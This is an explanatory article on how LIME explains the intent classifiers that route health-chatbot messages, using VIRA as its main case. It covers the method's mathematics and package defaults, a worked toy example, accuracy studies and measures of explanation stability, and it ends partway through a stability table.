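# Explaining intent classifiers with LIME: how the explanations are made, how reliable they are, and whether they help users judge a health chatbot's advice

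## How a health chatbot chooses its answer, and what an explanation of that choice is

A health chatbot answers questions about health on a website or in a messaging app. Some health chatbots write each reply with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Others choose from answers that medical experts wrote in advance. An intent classifier makes this choice. It is a model that assigns a user's message to one of a fixed list of questions or purposes, called intents, and gives a probability for each. If it picks the wrong intent, the user gets an expert-written answer to a different question.

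LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a technique for finding which words in a message led a classifier to its choice. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it for classifiers of any type, aiming to help people judge whether to trust a prediction by showing them what it is based on. For a health chatbot, those people might be developers looking for faults before release, or users deciding what to do about a symptom after reading the chatbot's answer.

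### One message on its way to an answer

Suppose a user types "fever after second jab" into VIRA, the Vaccine Information Resource Assistant. Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and IBM Research launched this COVID-19 vaccine chatbot in July 2021, and Gretz, Toledo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, describe its parts in enough detail to follow the message through. (The message is invented, and so are its probabilities below.)

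VIRA first checks the message against a dictionary of offensive words and gives a generic reply if it finds a match. Next, a classifier labels the message as a greeting, a farewell, a positive or negative reaction, a concern or a query. Only concerns and queries go on to the intent classifier. The example will probably be labeled as a concern or a query, even though it has no verb or question mark.

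The intent classifier is RoBERTa-large, a neural network with 354 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers. The VIRA team fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on labelled vaccine questions. In classifiers of this design a last layer computes a score *z* for each intent, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For intent *k* out of 181:

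*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₁₈₁)]

Many of VIRA's 181 intents are close to the example. One is about the vaccine's side effects in general, another is about whether they are worse after the second shot, and a third is about taking a pain reliever. Suppose the classifier gives these intents probabilities of 0.62, 0.21 and 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.12 over the other 178.

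The chatbot compares the probability of the most probable intent with a confidence threshold, which is 0.296 for VIRA. Here the probability is 0.62, which is above the threshold, so VIRA treats the message as a question about side effects. It then sends a randomly chosen answer from the several expert-written ones in its database for that question, all of which are at most 280 characters long. If no intent had reached the threshold, VIRA would have shown the user a menu of the three most probable intents, with options to reject all three or to indicate that the message was not a concern. Users also see this menu if they give an answer a thumbs-down.

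The team set the threshold at 0.296, the lowest value that kept precision above 0.85 on a set of held-back examples. That sounds low for medical information, though it is about fifty times the 0.006 that each of the 181 intents would get if the probability were spread evenly. With this threshold, VIRA can answer even when the classifier has put 70% of its probability on other intents. The stored answers depend only on the chosen intent, so users can't tell from the wording whether the probability was 0.30 or 0.95.

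### How often the classifier is right

To get training data, Gretz and colleagues asked 18 crowd workers per intent to write three phrasings each, as if chatting with a knowledgeable friend. After cleaning, they had 7,990 phrasings, 20 to 100 per intent, including 324 from real conversations. They trained the classifier on 5,169 of them and tested it on 2,139. Precision on the test set was 0.88, meaning that when the classifier named an intent, it was right 88% of the time. Recall was 0.77, meaning that it found the right intent for 77% of the messages and gave a wrong one or none for the rest. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82.

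Real users write differently from paid crowd workers, and the evidence on them is more limited. The team drew 200 pairs of a real message and the intent the classifier had assigned to it, replaced the intent with a random other one in half of the pairs, and asked three annotators whether the two texts meant the same. The classifier's accuracy was 0.85. This figure somewhat overstates its performance because random swaps are easy to reject. If the annotators rejected all 100 swapped pairs, they accepted only about 70 of the 100 genuine ones. The pairs also came from the more common intents, on messages where the classifier had cleared its threshold.

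Users in an early study were still fairly satisfied. *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot* (Weeks and colleagues, 2023) tested a version with 100 intents on young adults and health workers, and 45 of 58 called its responses relevant. The study excluded people who firmly refused vaccination. Users can also judge whether a response is relevant by reading it, but they usually can't tell that way whether it is correct.

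A more recent study, *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* (Rahman, Pechmann and Harris, 2026), used messier messages. It drew more than 82,000 of them from 45 online support groups for people giving up smoking, which ran during two clinical trials between 2012 and 2019. Research assistants sorted the messages into 25 intents, including cravings, relapses, nicotine patches that fall off and signs of nicotine overdose. Off-topic chat made up 56% of the messages, while the overdose intent had 129 messages. The classifier was Llama-3 8B, an openly available language model from Meta, to which the team added a layer that outputs a probability for each intent instead of text.

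| Version of the model | F1 on full test set, every intent counting equally | F1 on full test set, weighted by frequency | Recall on full test set, every intent counting equally | The two F1 scores on the reduced, corrected test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.41 / 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned with most off-topic messages removed | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.91 |
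| The same, with labelling errors corrected | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.90 |

The best scores, 0.88 and 0.91, apply only to a test set from which the team had removed most off-topic messages. An expert had also corrected its labels where the model and the annotators disagreed. The full test set is closer to a live chat. On that set, plain fine-tuning has the best F1, but its scores are only modestly better than the 0.67 and 0.84 that BERT, a much older model, had reached on nearly the same data.

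Rahman and colleagues nevertheless prefer the versions with fewer off-topic messages, because those miss fewer of the rare intents. But nearly 4,700 off-topic messages are then classified as on-topic, compared with about 5,500 messages that actually are on-topic. They think an unneeded encouraging message does little harm in a stop-smoking group, though they concede it could drive users away. Unneeded answers are more worrying when they deal with symptoms. Rahman and colleagues set no confidence threshold, and they have not yet built the chatbot that would send the answers, so the effect on users is unknown.

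The labelling also shows that the "right" intent is partly a convention. "Started my 5th day the struggle is real today" reports both success and difficulty. The annotators' rules assign it to cravings because help with cravings is the more useful reply, but the model might classify it as being smoke-free. An expert who reviewed the labels found that trained annotators often mislabelled such mixed messages.

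### What intent classifiers still do in 2026

*Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication* (2023), a systematic review, found six vaccine chatbots, only one of which could write its own replies. Generated text has since become common in health chatbots, but many still use classifiers.

The classifier often works as a router. According to *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (2026), Safespace, a mental-health chatbot for students, uses text classifiers to determine the state of the conversation, such as whether the user has opened up emotionally, and GPT-4 then writes a reply to suit that state. JUN, a chatbot for underserved populations, has a pipeline similar to VIRA's but with different components, and the language model itself does the classifying. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* (2026) describes how the system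 retrieves similar messages from a collection of 5,738 examples, adds them to the prompt, and gives a supportive but noncommittal reply when confidence falls below a threshold.

Classifiers also act as safety filters. Suzy, a chatbot for people in recovery from substance use, first passes every incoming message through a safety router (*Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, 2026). One system in the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) bypasses ChatGPT when it detects talk of suicide or self-harm, and instead sends fixed text that points to crisis lines.

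Some services are allowed to send only text that someone has approved. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on the European Union's rules for patient-support chatbots, discusses designs that fetch answers from a curated repository. Developers can trace each response to a source document, which simplifies the paperwork for a medical device, but they still have to validate the step that matches questions to answers. According to the paper, no purely generative model is known to have obtained a classification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

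According to *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (2026), a review of chatbots for heart and metabolic disease, users typically perceive one conversational partner rather than a set of modules. So a user who sees an explanation of the routing could easily mistake it for an explanation of the reply.

Whether a developer should still train a classifier or instead prompt a language model with the list of intents depends on the list. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, which was given no examples. On ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude 84.1%. On CLINC150, which has 150 everyday intents plus 1,000 messages that fit none of them, the two were statistically tied, with RoBERTa at 89.1% and Claude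 at 88.5%. RoBERTa did better on messages that fit an intent (96.0% to 89.2%), but Claude caught far more of the messages that fit none (85.6% to 58.1%). The second difference may matter more for a health chatbot, because a message outside the list should get the fallback rather than an answer meant for a different question.

The trained classifier is much faster, taking a median of 2.4 milliseconds per message compared with 981. This difference also matters when a developer wants explanations, because LIME has to query the classifier many times to produce each one.

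Other comparisons give similar, though slightly mixed, results. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned models matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at lower cost, but its data were film reviews and topic labels, not intents. On BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' questions with 77 intents, *DeepOpen* (2026) reached 94.1% with a fine-tuned classifier in the best of three training runs. *RuleChef* (2026) reports over 98% for a prompted language model on the same collection, but it used only 200 messages and 25 intents, an easier task.

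Prompted models also sometimes return an intent that isn't on the list they were given. In *TRACER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to choose among 150 intents but made up seven more, including "pause_music". A chatbot with stored answers has no answer for an invented intent. None of these comparisons uses health messages or the strongest language models of autumn 2026, so the accuracy gaps could well have changed. The differences in speed and control over the output seem more likely to last.

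### What an explanation of the intent explains

A LIME explanation for "fever after second jab" is a short list of words with weights, perhaps a large positive weight on "fever" and a smaller one on "jab". LIME gets the weights by deleting words and recording how the classifier's probabilities change. The explanation is *local*, meaning it covers only this prediction. The word "fever" might count for much less in "can I have the vaccine with hay fever". The explanation is also *post-hoc*, meaning a separate procedure computes it after the prediction, so running LIME doesn't change the model or VIRA's answer.

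Such an explanation covers only why the chatbot assigned the message to an intent. A user who sees "fever" highlighted learns why the chatbot treated the message as a question about side effects, but not why the advice is medically right. Experts wrote the advice after consulting trials and guidelines, and the classifier uses none of that reasoning. *IVAC's VIRA Chatbot Receives Silver Anthem Award* (Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, 2023) reports that VIRA's answers changed weekly as evidence came in. If the experts revised the text about fever, or an editor pasted in the wrong paragraph, the advice would change, but the classifier would still assign the message to the same intent with the same probability, and LIME would still put its weight on "fever".

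The 2016 LIME paper tested trust in a way that fits this limit. It counted a prediction as untrustworthy if the prediction changed when the experimenters removed features they had marked as untrustworthy. By that standard, the side-effects prediction is trustworthy if it depends on "fever" and not on incidental wording. That standard is reasonable for judging the routing, but a prediction that meets it could still lead to a poor answer for a person whose fever has lasted six days.

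An explanation of the routing can be good or bad in several respects. *Faithfulness* is whether it correctly describes what the classifier's output depends on. If it names "fever" as decisive, deleting "fever" should lower the side-effects probability. *Stability* is whether it stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, two runs of LIME with different random seeds should both rank "fever" first. *Plausibility* is whether it looks reasonable to a person. This is the only one of the three that a user in a chat window can judge, and a highlight on "fever" would look reasonable even if the classifier had relied on "after".

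The remaining terms concern the user. *Trust* is an attitude, such as the belief that VIRA usually gives sound advice. *Reliance* is acting on the advice. Someone who stays at home with a fever because VIRA called it a normal side effect is relying on VIRA, even if they doubt it. *Calibrated trust* matches how good the system is, so the user accepts the side-effects answer when it is right for them and rejects it when it is not. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

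A user's trust may also be in the vaccine, the institutions behind it, or the chatbot. Friedman, Sedoc and colleagues (2022), in *VIRATrustData*, had crowd workers label 3,025 messages from VIRA's users for signs of trust. A quarter showed low trust in the vaccine or the institutions behind it, and 1% showed low trust in the chatbot. Few messages showed high trust in the chatbot either, since 62% gave no clear sign either way, and the high trust that annotators did see was almost always in the vaccine. Someone may fear the second jab and still believe that VIRA reports the official advice correctly, so researchers who ask people whether they "trust" an answer have to specify what kind of trust they mean.

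## Producing a LIME explanation for one message

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so the same procedure works on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a decision tree or a language model that a developer can reach only over the internet.

### The steps

*Why Should I Trust You?* explains a prediction such as VIRA's choice of the side-effects intent for "fever after second jab" in five steps:

1. List the distinct words of the message and mark each as present (1) or absent (0). The full message is 1, 1, 1, 1. RoBERTa's own numbers mean nothing to a person, so LIME uses the ones and zeros for the explanation only.
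2. Make perturbed samples, which are copies of the message with some words deleted. LIME picks at random how many words to delete, then which ones. "Fever second" is one such sample, with the marks 1, 0, 1, 0.
3. Send every sample to the classifier and record the probability of the side-effects intent.
4. Give each sample a weight that shrinks as more words go missing, so that texts close to the original count most.
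5. Fit a surrogate model, a simple linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros.

The surrogate for a message with *d* distinct words has the form

*g*(*z*′) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*_d*z*_d

where *z*₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if not, and so on. The coefficients *w*₁ to *w*_d are the word weights. A positive weight means that the word tends to raise the probability of the side-effects intent, and a negative one that it tends to lower it. Usually a developer sees them as word highlights: the message with the heavily weighted words in colour.

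LIME relies on the assumption that a formula this simple can approximate RoBERTa well enough near one message, so the samples closest to that message get the most influence. The formula is far too simple to describe everything RoBERTa does with vaccine questions.

### What the fit minimises

The paper writes the explanation of a message *x* as

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*) ]

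Here *f* is the classifier's probability for the intent, *G* is the set of allowed surrogates, and argmin means "the *g* that makes the bracket smallest". *L* measures how badly the surrogate matches the classifier near the message, and Ω measures how complicated the surrogate is. For text, *L* is a weighted sum of squared errors over all perturbed samples:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π_x) = Σ π_x(*z*) · ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′) )²

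In this sum, *z* is the text of a sample and *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros. The sample weight is π_x(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where *D* is the cosine distance between the sample and the message, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Ω limits the surrogate to *K* words. It is zero if at most *K* words have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise. Finding the best *K* words exactly would mean trying every combination, which soon becomes impractical. The paper instead uses an approximation called K-Lasso, which picks *K* words with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the weights of those words by ordinary least squares.

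### The software and its defaults

Most LIME users run lime, a free Python package from Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who co-wrote the 2016 paper. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) studied the package's text version as it stood in October 2020 and derived formulas for the word weights it produces.

In that version LIME draws the number of deletions *s* uniformly from 1 to *d*, then picks which *s* words to delete, again uniformly. If a word occurs several times, every copy goes. The sample weight then depends only on the number of deletions:

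π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*))² / (2ν²) )

The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default, but it appears as 25 in the code because the package multiplies the cosine distance by 100. LIME generates 5,000 samples and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau omit the penalty from their analysis because it has little effect with 5,000 samples and a message of only a few dozen words.

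Those defaults are still in place. The newest entry on the package's GitHub *Releases* page is the end of support for Python 2, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last update as 25 July 2024. The package is dormant but still popular, with about 217,000 downloads in one month according to its ecosyste.ms page. The table, based on lime's reference documentation, covers the settings that matter most for an intent classifier.

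| Setting | Default for text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 | Queries to the classifier per explanation |
| Kernel width | 25 (0.25 in the formula) | How quickly samples lose influence as deletions mount |
| Intent to explain | The one at index 1 in the classifier's list | Usually the wrong one, unless the developer changes it |
| Words in the explanation | At most 10 | The limit *K* |
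| Choice of words | Step by step if *K* is 6 or less, otherwise by largest weight | Replaces K-Lasso, which is still available as an option |
| Removing a word | Delete all its copies | The alternative is to mask each position separately |
| Splitting the text | At every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore | Decides what counts as a word |

In a copy of the source code on uithub, the 5,000 samples include the intact message exactly once. The package also takes the square root of the paper's sample weight, which produces the 2 in front of ν². Anyone who copies a value of σ from the paper into the code therefore gets a wider kernel than intended.

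### A worked example

Suppose we replace VIRA's classifier with a toy one that returns 1 for side effects if a text contains both "fever" and "jab", and 0 otherwise. This rule is simple enough that anyone can check whether LIME's explanation makes sense.

"Fever after second jab" has four distinct words, so there are only 15 ways to delete at least one of them.

| Words deleted | Different texts | Sample weight | Share of total weight | Texts that get a 1 |
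|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.866 | 58% | "fever second jab", "fever after jab" |
| 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 33% | "fever jab" |
| 3 | 4 | 0.135 | 9% | none |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.02% | none |

LIME draws the number of deletions uniformly, so each row gets about 1,250 of the samples. A quarter of the queries therefore use a text with no words left and have almost no influence on the result.

With many samples the word weights settle on fixed values, and Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give them. The ingredients are averages of the sample weights. The plain average is α₀ = (0.866 + 0.503 + 0.135 + 0.0003)/4 = 0.376. For α₁, only samples that still contain one particular word count. That word survives in three quarters of the samples with one deletion, half of those with two and a quarter of those with three, so

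α₁ = (0.75 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.503 + 0.25 × 0.135)/4 = 0.234

Similarly, α₂ = 0.129 is the average over samples that still contain two particular words, and α₃ = 0.054 is the average for three.

The rule treats "fever" and "jab" alike, so they share one word weight, *b*. "After" and "second" share another, *c*, and the surrogate also has an intercept, *a*. Minimising the weighted squared error leads to three equations:

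α₀*a* + 2α₁*b* + 2α₁*c* = α₂

α₁*a* + (α₁ + α₂)*b* + 2α₂*c* = α₂

α₁*a* + 2α₂*b* + (α₁ + α₂)*c* = α₃

Their solution is *a* = −0.355, *b* = 0.64 and *c* = −0.08. The ridge penalty would change these by less than 0.01. "Fever" and "jab" stand out, as they should.

The rule ignores "after" and "second", yet both words get small negative weights. This happens because no weighted sum can reproduce a rule that needs two words at once, and some of the resulting error ends up on the other words. The texts with one deletion account for most of the weighting in the fit. Of these, the two that get a 0, "after second jab" and "fever after second", contain both "after" and "second", while the two that get a 1 each lack one of them. The fit therefore gives "after" and "second" slightly negative weights. A user who saw "second" in the colour for evidence against side effects would be seeing an artefact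 of the method.

The size of a weight is also easy to misread. The README file that comes with the code suggests subtracting the weights of removed words from the probability. In its example, a classifier assigns a newsgroup post to atheism with a probability of 0.58. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.11, so removing both should lower the probability to about 0.33 (the file has 0.31, by mistake). In the toy example, this method predicts 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for the message without "fever", but the true answer is 0. Deleting "fever" lowers the output by 1 if "jab" is still there and by 0 if it isn't, and the weight of 0.64 is a compromise between the two. The surrogate is also wrong for the intact message, where it predicts 0.77 instead of 1.

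### What the theory guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME gives sensible explanations, at least for models so simple that the right one is obvious, and found that it mostly does.

If a classifier returns 1 whenever one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0, because a linear formula can reproduce this rule exactly.

When a rule needs several words at once, those words still get clearly larger weights than the rest, but the gap narrows as the rule gets longer. With a very wide kernel, their formulas give a gap of 6/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] for a rule that needs *p* words, which is 1 for one word, 0.5 for two, 0.3 for three and 0.2 for four. The toy example has a gap of 0.72 because the default kernel is narrower. So when several words in a message get middling weights and none stands out, they may well be decisive in combination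 even though each is unimportant alone.

Explanations are also linear in the model, meaning that if two models' outputs are added together, their word weights add too. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Linearity holds for any classifier, including RoBERTa, because least squares computes each word weight as a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs.

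Linearity makes it possible to calculate the weights for small decision trees. One tree in the paper returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Its formula is *z*₁ + *z*₂*z*₃ − *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃, where *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ stand for "food", "about" and "everything". With a very wide kernel, the weight of "food" is about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 higher than the weights of irrelevant words, and the weights of "about" and "everything" are each about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 higher. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, and the results matched their predictions. The word that the tree checks first got the largest weight, and the words outside the tree got almost none.

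They also studied linear models that score a text by its TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. For these models, the LIME weight of a word is about 1.36 times the product of its model coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The derivation of this formula assumes an extremely wide kernel, but the formula also agreed well with 100 LIME runs at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words.

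These results are reassuring because a method that failed on a one-word rule should not be used for anything harder. But they may not carry over to RoBERTa, which is neither a small tree nor a linear model and reacts to word order and to combinations of words across the whole message. Mardaoui and Garreau leave more complex models to future work. Their analysis also omits the step in which the package selects which words to show.

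### Which intents to explain

LIME explains each intent separately, so a developer with VIRA's 181 intents has to choose which ones to explain. By default, the package explains class 1, evidently because it was made for classifiers with two classes, numbered 0 and 1. With 181 intents, class 1 is whichever intent is second in the list, and its word weights can look normal even if the classifier gave it a probability of only 0.001. The option `top_labels` makes LIME explain the most probable intents instead.

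The obvious intent to explain is the one the chatbot acted on. The second most probable intent is also worth explaining, because many routing errors are mix-ups between similar intents, such as general and second-shot side effects. This needs no extra queries, because every query returns the probabilities of all the intents and the package reuses them for each intent it explains. When VIRA shows its menu of three intents, a developer can explain all three at once.

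Because LIME's explanations are linear, a developer can compare two intents by subtracting one set of word weights from the other. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that "fever" has a weight of 0.30 for general side effects and 0.10 for second-shot side effects, while "second" has weights of 0.02 and 0.15. Subtracting the second-shot weights from the general ones leaves 0.20 for "fever" and −0.13 for "second". These differences explain why the classifier preferred the general intent, since "fever" favoured it by more than "second" favoured the second-shot intent. The subtraction is exact only if both explanations include the same words, so the developer should turn word selection off.

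The intent probabilities add up to 1, so a word's weights across all 181 intents add up to zero. If "fever" raises the probability of side effects, it has to lower the other intents' probabilities by the same total. A negative weight for one intent may therefore just mean that the word strongly raises the probability of another.

### How many words, and what counts as a word

*Why Should I Trust You?* keeps *K*, the limit on the number of words in an explanation, the same for all messages but suggests that it could be as large as the user can handle. The package's default of 10 suits newsgroup posts. Many chat messages have fewer than 10 words, so the limit has no effect and every word, even "after", gets a weight and a colour.

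A lower limit gives a cleaner display but changes the weights, because the package refits the surrogate using only the selected words. In the toy example, "fever" and "jab" each have a weight of 0.64 when all four words are included and 0.67 when only these two are. With *K* = 1, the random draw determines which of the two is kept, with a weight of 0.55, so half the time a user would see "jab" but not "fever". Two or three words is probably the sensible minimum for users, and developers looking for faults have little reason to hide any.

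LIME's default way of splitting text can also cause problems in health messages. It breaks "COVID-19" into "COVID" and "19", and "can't breathe" into "can", "t" and "breathe". LIME can then delete the "t" on its own and send "can' breathe" to the classifier. LIME also treats "Fever" and "fever" as different words by default. Developers can supply their own splitting function to keep "can't" whole or treat "second jab" as one unit.

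Phrases are useful units when the meaning depends on a combination of words. A surrogate with an extra term for "fever and jab both present" would reproduce the toy rule exactly, with a weight of 1 on the pair and 0 on everything else. eli5, another implementation of LIME, uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words by default. Neighbouring pairs would include "second jab", but "fever" and "jab" are two words apart in the intact message. Adding units also makes the explanation longer and means estimating more coefficients from the same samples.

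LIME can remove a word by deleting it or by masking it. With deletion, the default, the classifier receives "fever jab". With masking, it receives "fever UNKWORDZ UNKWORDZ jab", which keeps the remaining words in their places and lets LIME weigh two occurrences of the same word separately. The documentation recommends masking only for classifiers that use word order. RoBERTa and practically every other modern text classifier use word order, so the default suits an earlier generation of models. The wrapper in dianna's *Source code for lime_text* keeps the other defaults but switches to masking. However, "UNKWORDZ" is meaningless to RoBERTa, and the special mask symbol used in its training is a better replacement. The package has a setting for this.

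### What the queries cost

Producing an explanation takes mostly as long as making 5,000 predictions. In 2016 the LIME team needed under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest with 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes for a neural network that classifies images. At the speeds Rodrigues and Vas measured, an explanation would take 12 seconds with the fine-tuned RoBERTa and 82 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 if the queries ran one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but cost the same, because each query is a separate paid call with the full list of intents in its prompt.

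Most of these classifier calls are unnecessary for short messages. "Fever after second jab" has only 16 versions, including the original, yet the package sends 5,000 texts to the classifier without checking for repeats. A developer can store the answer for each text and reuse it, which cuts the job to 16 calls and about 16 seconds with Claude. The explanation stays the same if the model always gives the same answer for the same text. Any message with up to 12 distinct words has at most 4,096 versions, so for most chat messages, querying every version once would take fewer calls than sampling 5,000 times.

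The ferret library, which applies LIME to models like RoBERTa, sets the number of queries to the square of the number of tokens (the words and word pieces that the model reads), up to 5,000. A message of 20 tokens therefore takes 400 queries. Using fewer queries makes the word weights vary more from one run to the next.

Language models are also difficult to use with LIME, because it needs a probability for every intent and a prompted model typically replies with the name of only one. The 2016 paper allows a plain 1 or 0 instead, so a developer can record 1 when the model names the intent being explained and 0 when it names another. But this hides any change in the model's confidence that doesn't change its reply. If deleting "jab" lowers the confidence from 95% to 60%, the model still names the same intent, and LIME detects no effect.

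### SHAP and integrated gradients

LIME has two well-known alternatives, both from 2017. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, also works by removing words, and Mardaoui and Garreau name it as the notable exception to the lack of guarantees among such methods. It credits each word with the change in the output when that word is added, averaged over every order in which the words could be added to an empty message one at a time. In the toy example, the output changes from 0 to 1 once both "fever" and "jab" have been added. Each of them is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5, while "after" and "second" get exactly 0. SHAP's contributions always add up to the difference between the output for the full message and the output for the empty one, which makes them easier to read than LIME's 0.64 and −0.08. Exact SHAP values require the output for every version of the message, so for longer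 texts SHAP also relies on sampling and can take as much computation as LIME.

Integrated gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, moves in small steps from a neutral input, such as a row of blanks, to the real message, and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to each word. The words' contributions again add up to the total change in output. A few dozen to a few hundred steps are usually enough, which takes far less computation than 5,000 queries. But the method needs the model's parameters and an output that changes smoothly, so it can't explain the toy classifier, which jumps from 0 to 1, or a language model that the developer can only send prompts to. The VIRA team trained its own RoBERTa, so it could use any of the three methods.

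## Checking whether the explanation stays the same

An explanation of the same intent can change for four reasons. LIME may have drawn different perturbed samples because the random seed changed. The developer may have changed a setting such as the kernel width. The user may have worded the message differently, or the team may have retrained the classifier.

Changes in an explanation are pure noise only when LIME is rerun on the same message and classifier with the same settings. A new setting makes LIME fit a different surrogate to the same classifier, so the weights should shift somewhat. Rewording the message or retraining the classifier can change what the classifier depends on, and then a faithful explanation has to change too. A developer who sees "fever" drop from first place to third needs to know which of these happened before blaming LIME.

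### Measuring the difference between two explanations

The simplest measure is top-*K* overlap, the share of the *K* heaviest words in one explanation that are also among the *K* heaviest in the other. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. Neither measure depends on the order of the words within each list.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) does. It compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, with less and less weight:

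RBO = (1 − *p*) · [ *A*₁ + *p*·*A*₂ + *p*²·*A*₃ + … ]

Here *A*₁ is the top-1 overlap, *A*₂ the top-2 overlap, and so on. The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how far down the list the comparison effectively reaches. With *p* = 0.5, half the weight is on the top word.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give an example from a classifier that guesses a diagnosis from a description of symptoms. The patient complains of heartburn, choking when eating, stomach pain and vomiting. Changing "lot" to "lots" in one place and "vomit" to "puked" had this effect on the six heaviest words:

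| Rank | Original message | Edited message | Shared words so far | Overlap | Weight (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn | 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | eat | choking | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 3 | vomit | puked | 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 4 | choking | eat | 3 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 5 | feel | like | 3 | 0.60 | 0.031 |
| 6 | lot | pain | 3 | 0.50 | 0.016 |

Multiplying each overlap by its weight and adding the results gives an RBO of 0.74. Two identical six-word lists would score only 0.98, because the sum stops at the sixth word, so dividing by 0.98 gives a fairer score of 0.75. The top-3 overlap is 0.33, and the Jaccard index of the top three words is 1/5, or 0.2. RBO is much higher because "heartburn" stayed in first place. The other two measures also treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated words. If these counted as the same word, the top-3 overlap would be 0.67.

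Ties cause a different problem. In the toy example from the previous section, where the classifier returns 1 only if a text contains both "fever" and "jab", the two words have the same true weight, so random noise decides which comes first. Comparing "fever, jab" with "jab, fever" gives an RBO of only 0.33 after the same correction, even though the weights may differ by only 0.01. The weights are therefore worth checking as well as the ranks.

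### The random seed

To test for seed effects, a developer can run LIME repeatedly on the same message with everything else fixed. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) did this 100 times per document on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 online posts, and recorded the three words LIME picked each time. Their first classifier separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, every run picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another, LIME picked mostly uninformative words. On a second task, separating posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, different runs could pick different words, although that classifier was 91% accurate. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how repeatable its explanations are, and a developer has to check a range of messages.

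(Zhang and colleagues count all three of the repeated words as informative. But Netcom was an internet provider and Sternlight appears to be the surname of someone in the discussion, so the classifier may have been recognising a person as much as a topic.)

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested larger neural networks, including RoBERTa, on tweets, symptom descriptions and film reviews. They first varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for the tweets, 84% for the symptom descriptions and 71.5% for the much longer film reviews. These figures reflect both the change in the number of samples and the new random draw that came with it.

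Their later baseline is cleaner because it measures how much an explanation changes when only LIME's sampling changes. The table shows the average top-*K* overlap for RoBERTa, alongside the results for reworded texts, discussed below.

| Texts | Average length | *K* | Samples | Same text, run again | Words replaced at random | Replacements chosen to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 | 2 | 1,500 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
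| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 3 | 2,500 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | 230 | 5 | 4,500 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

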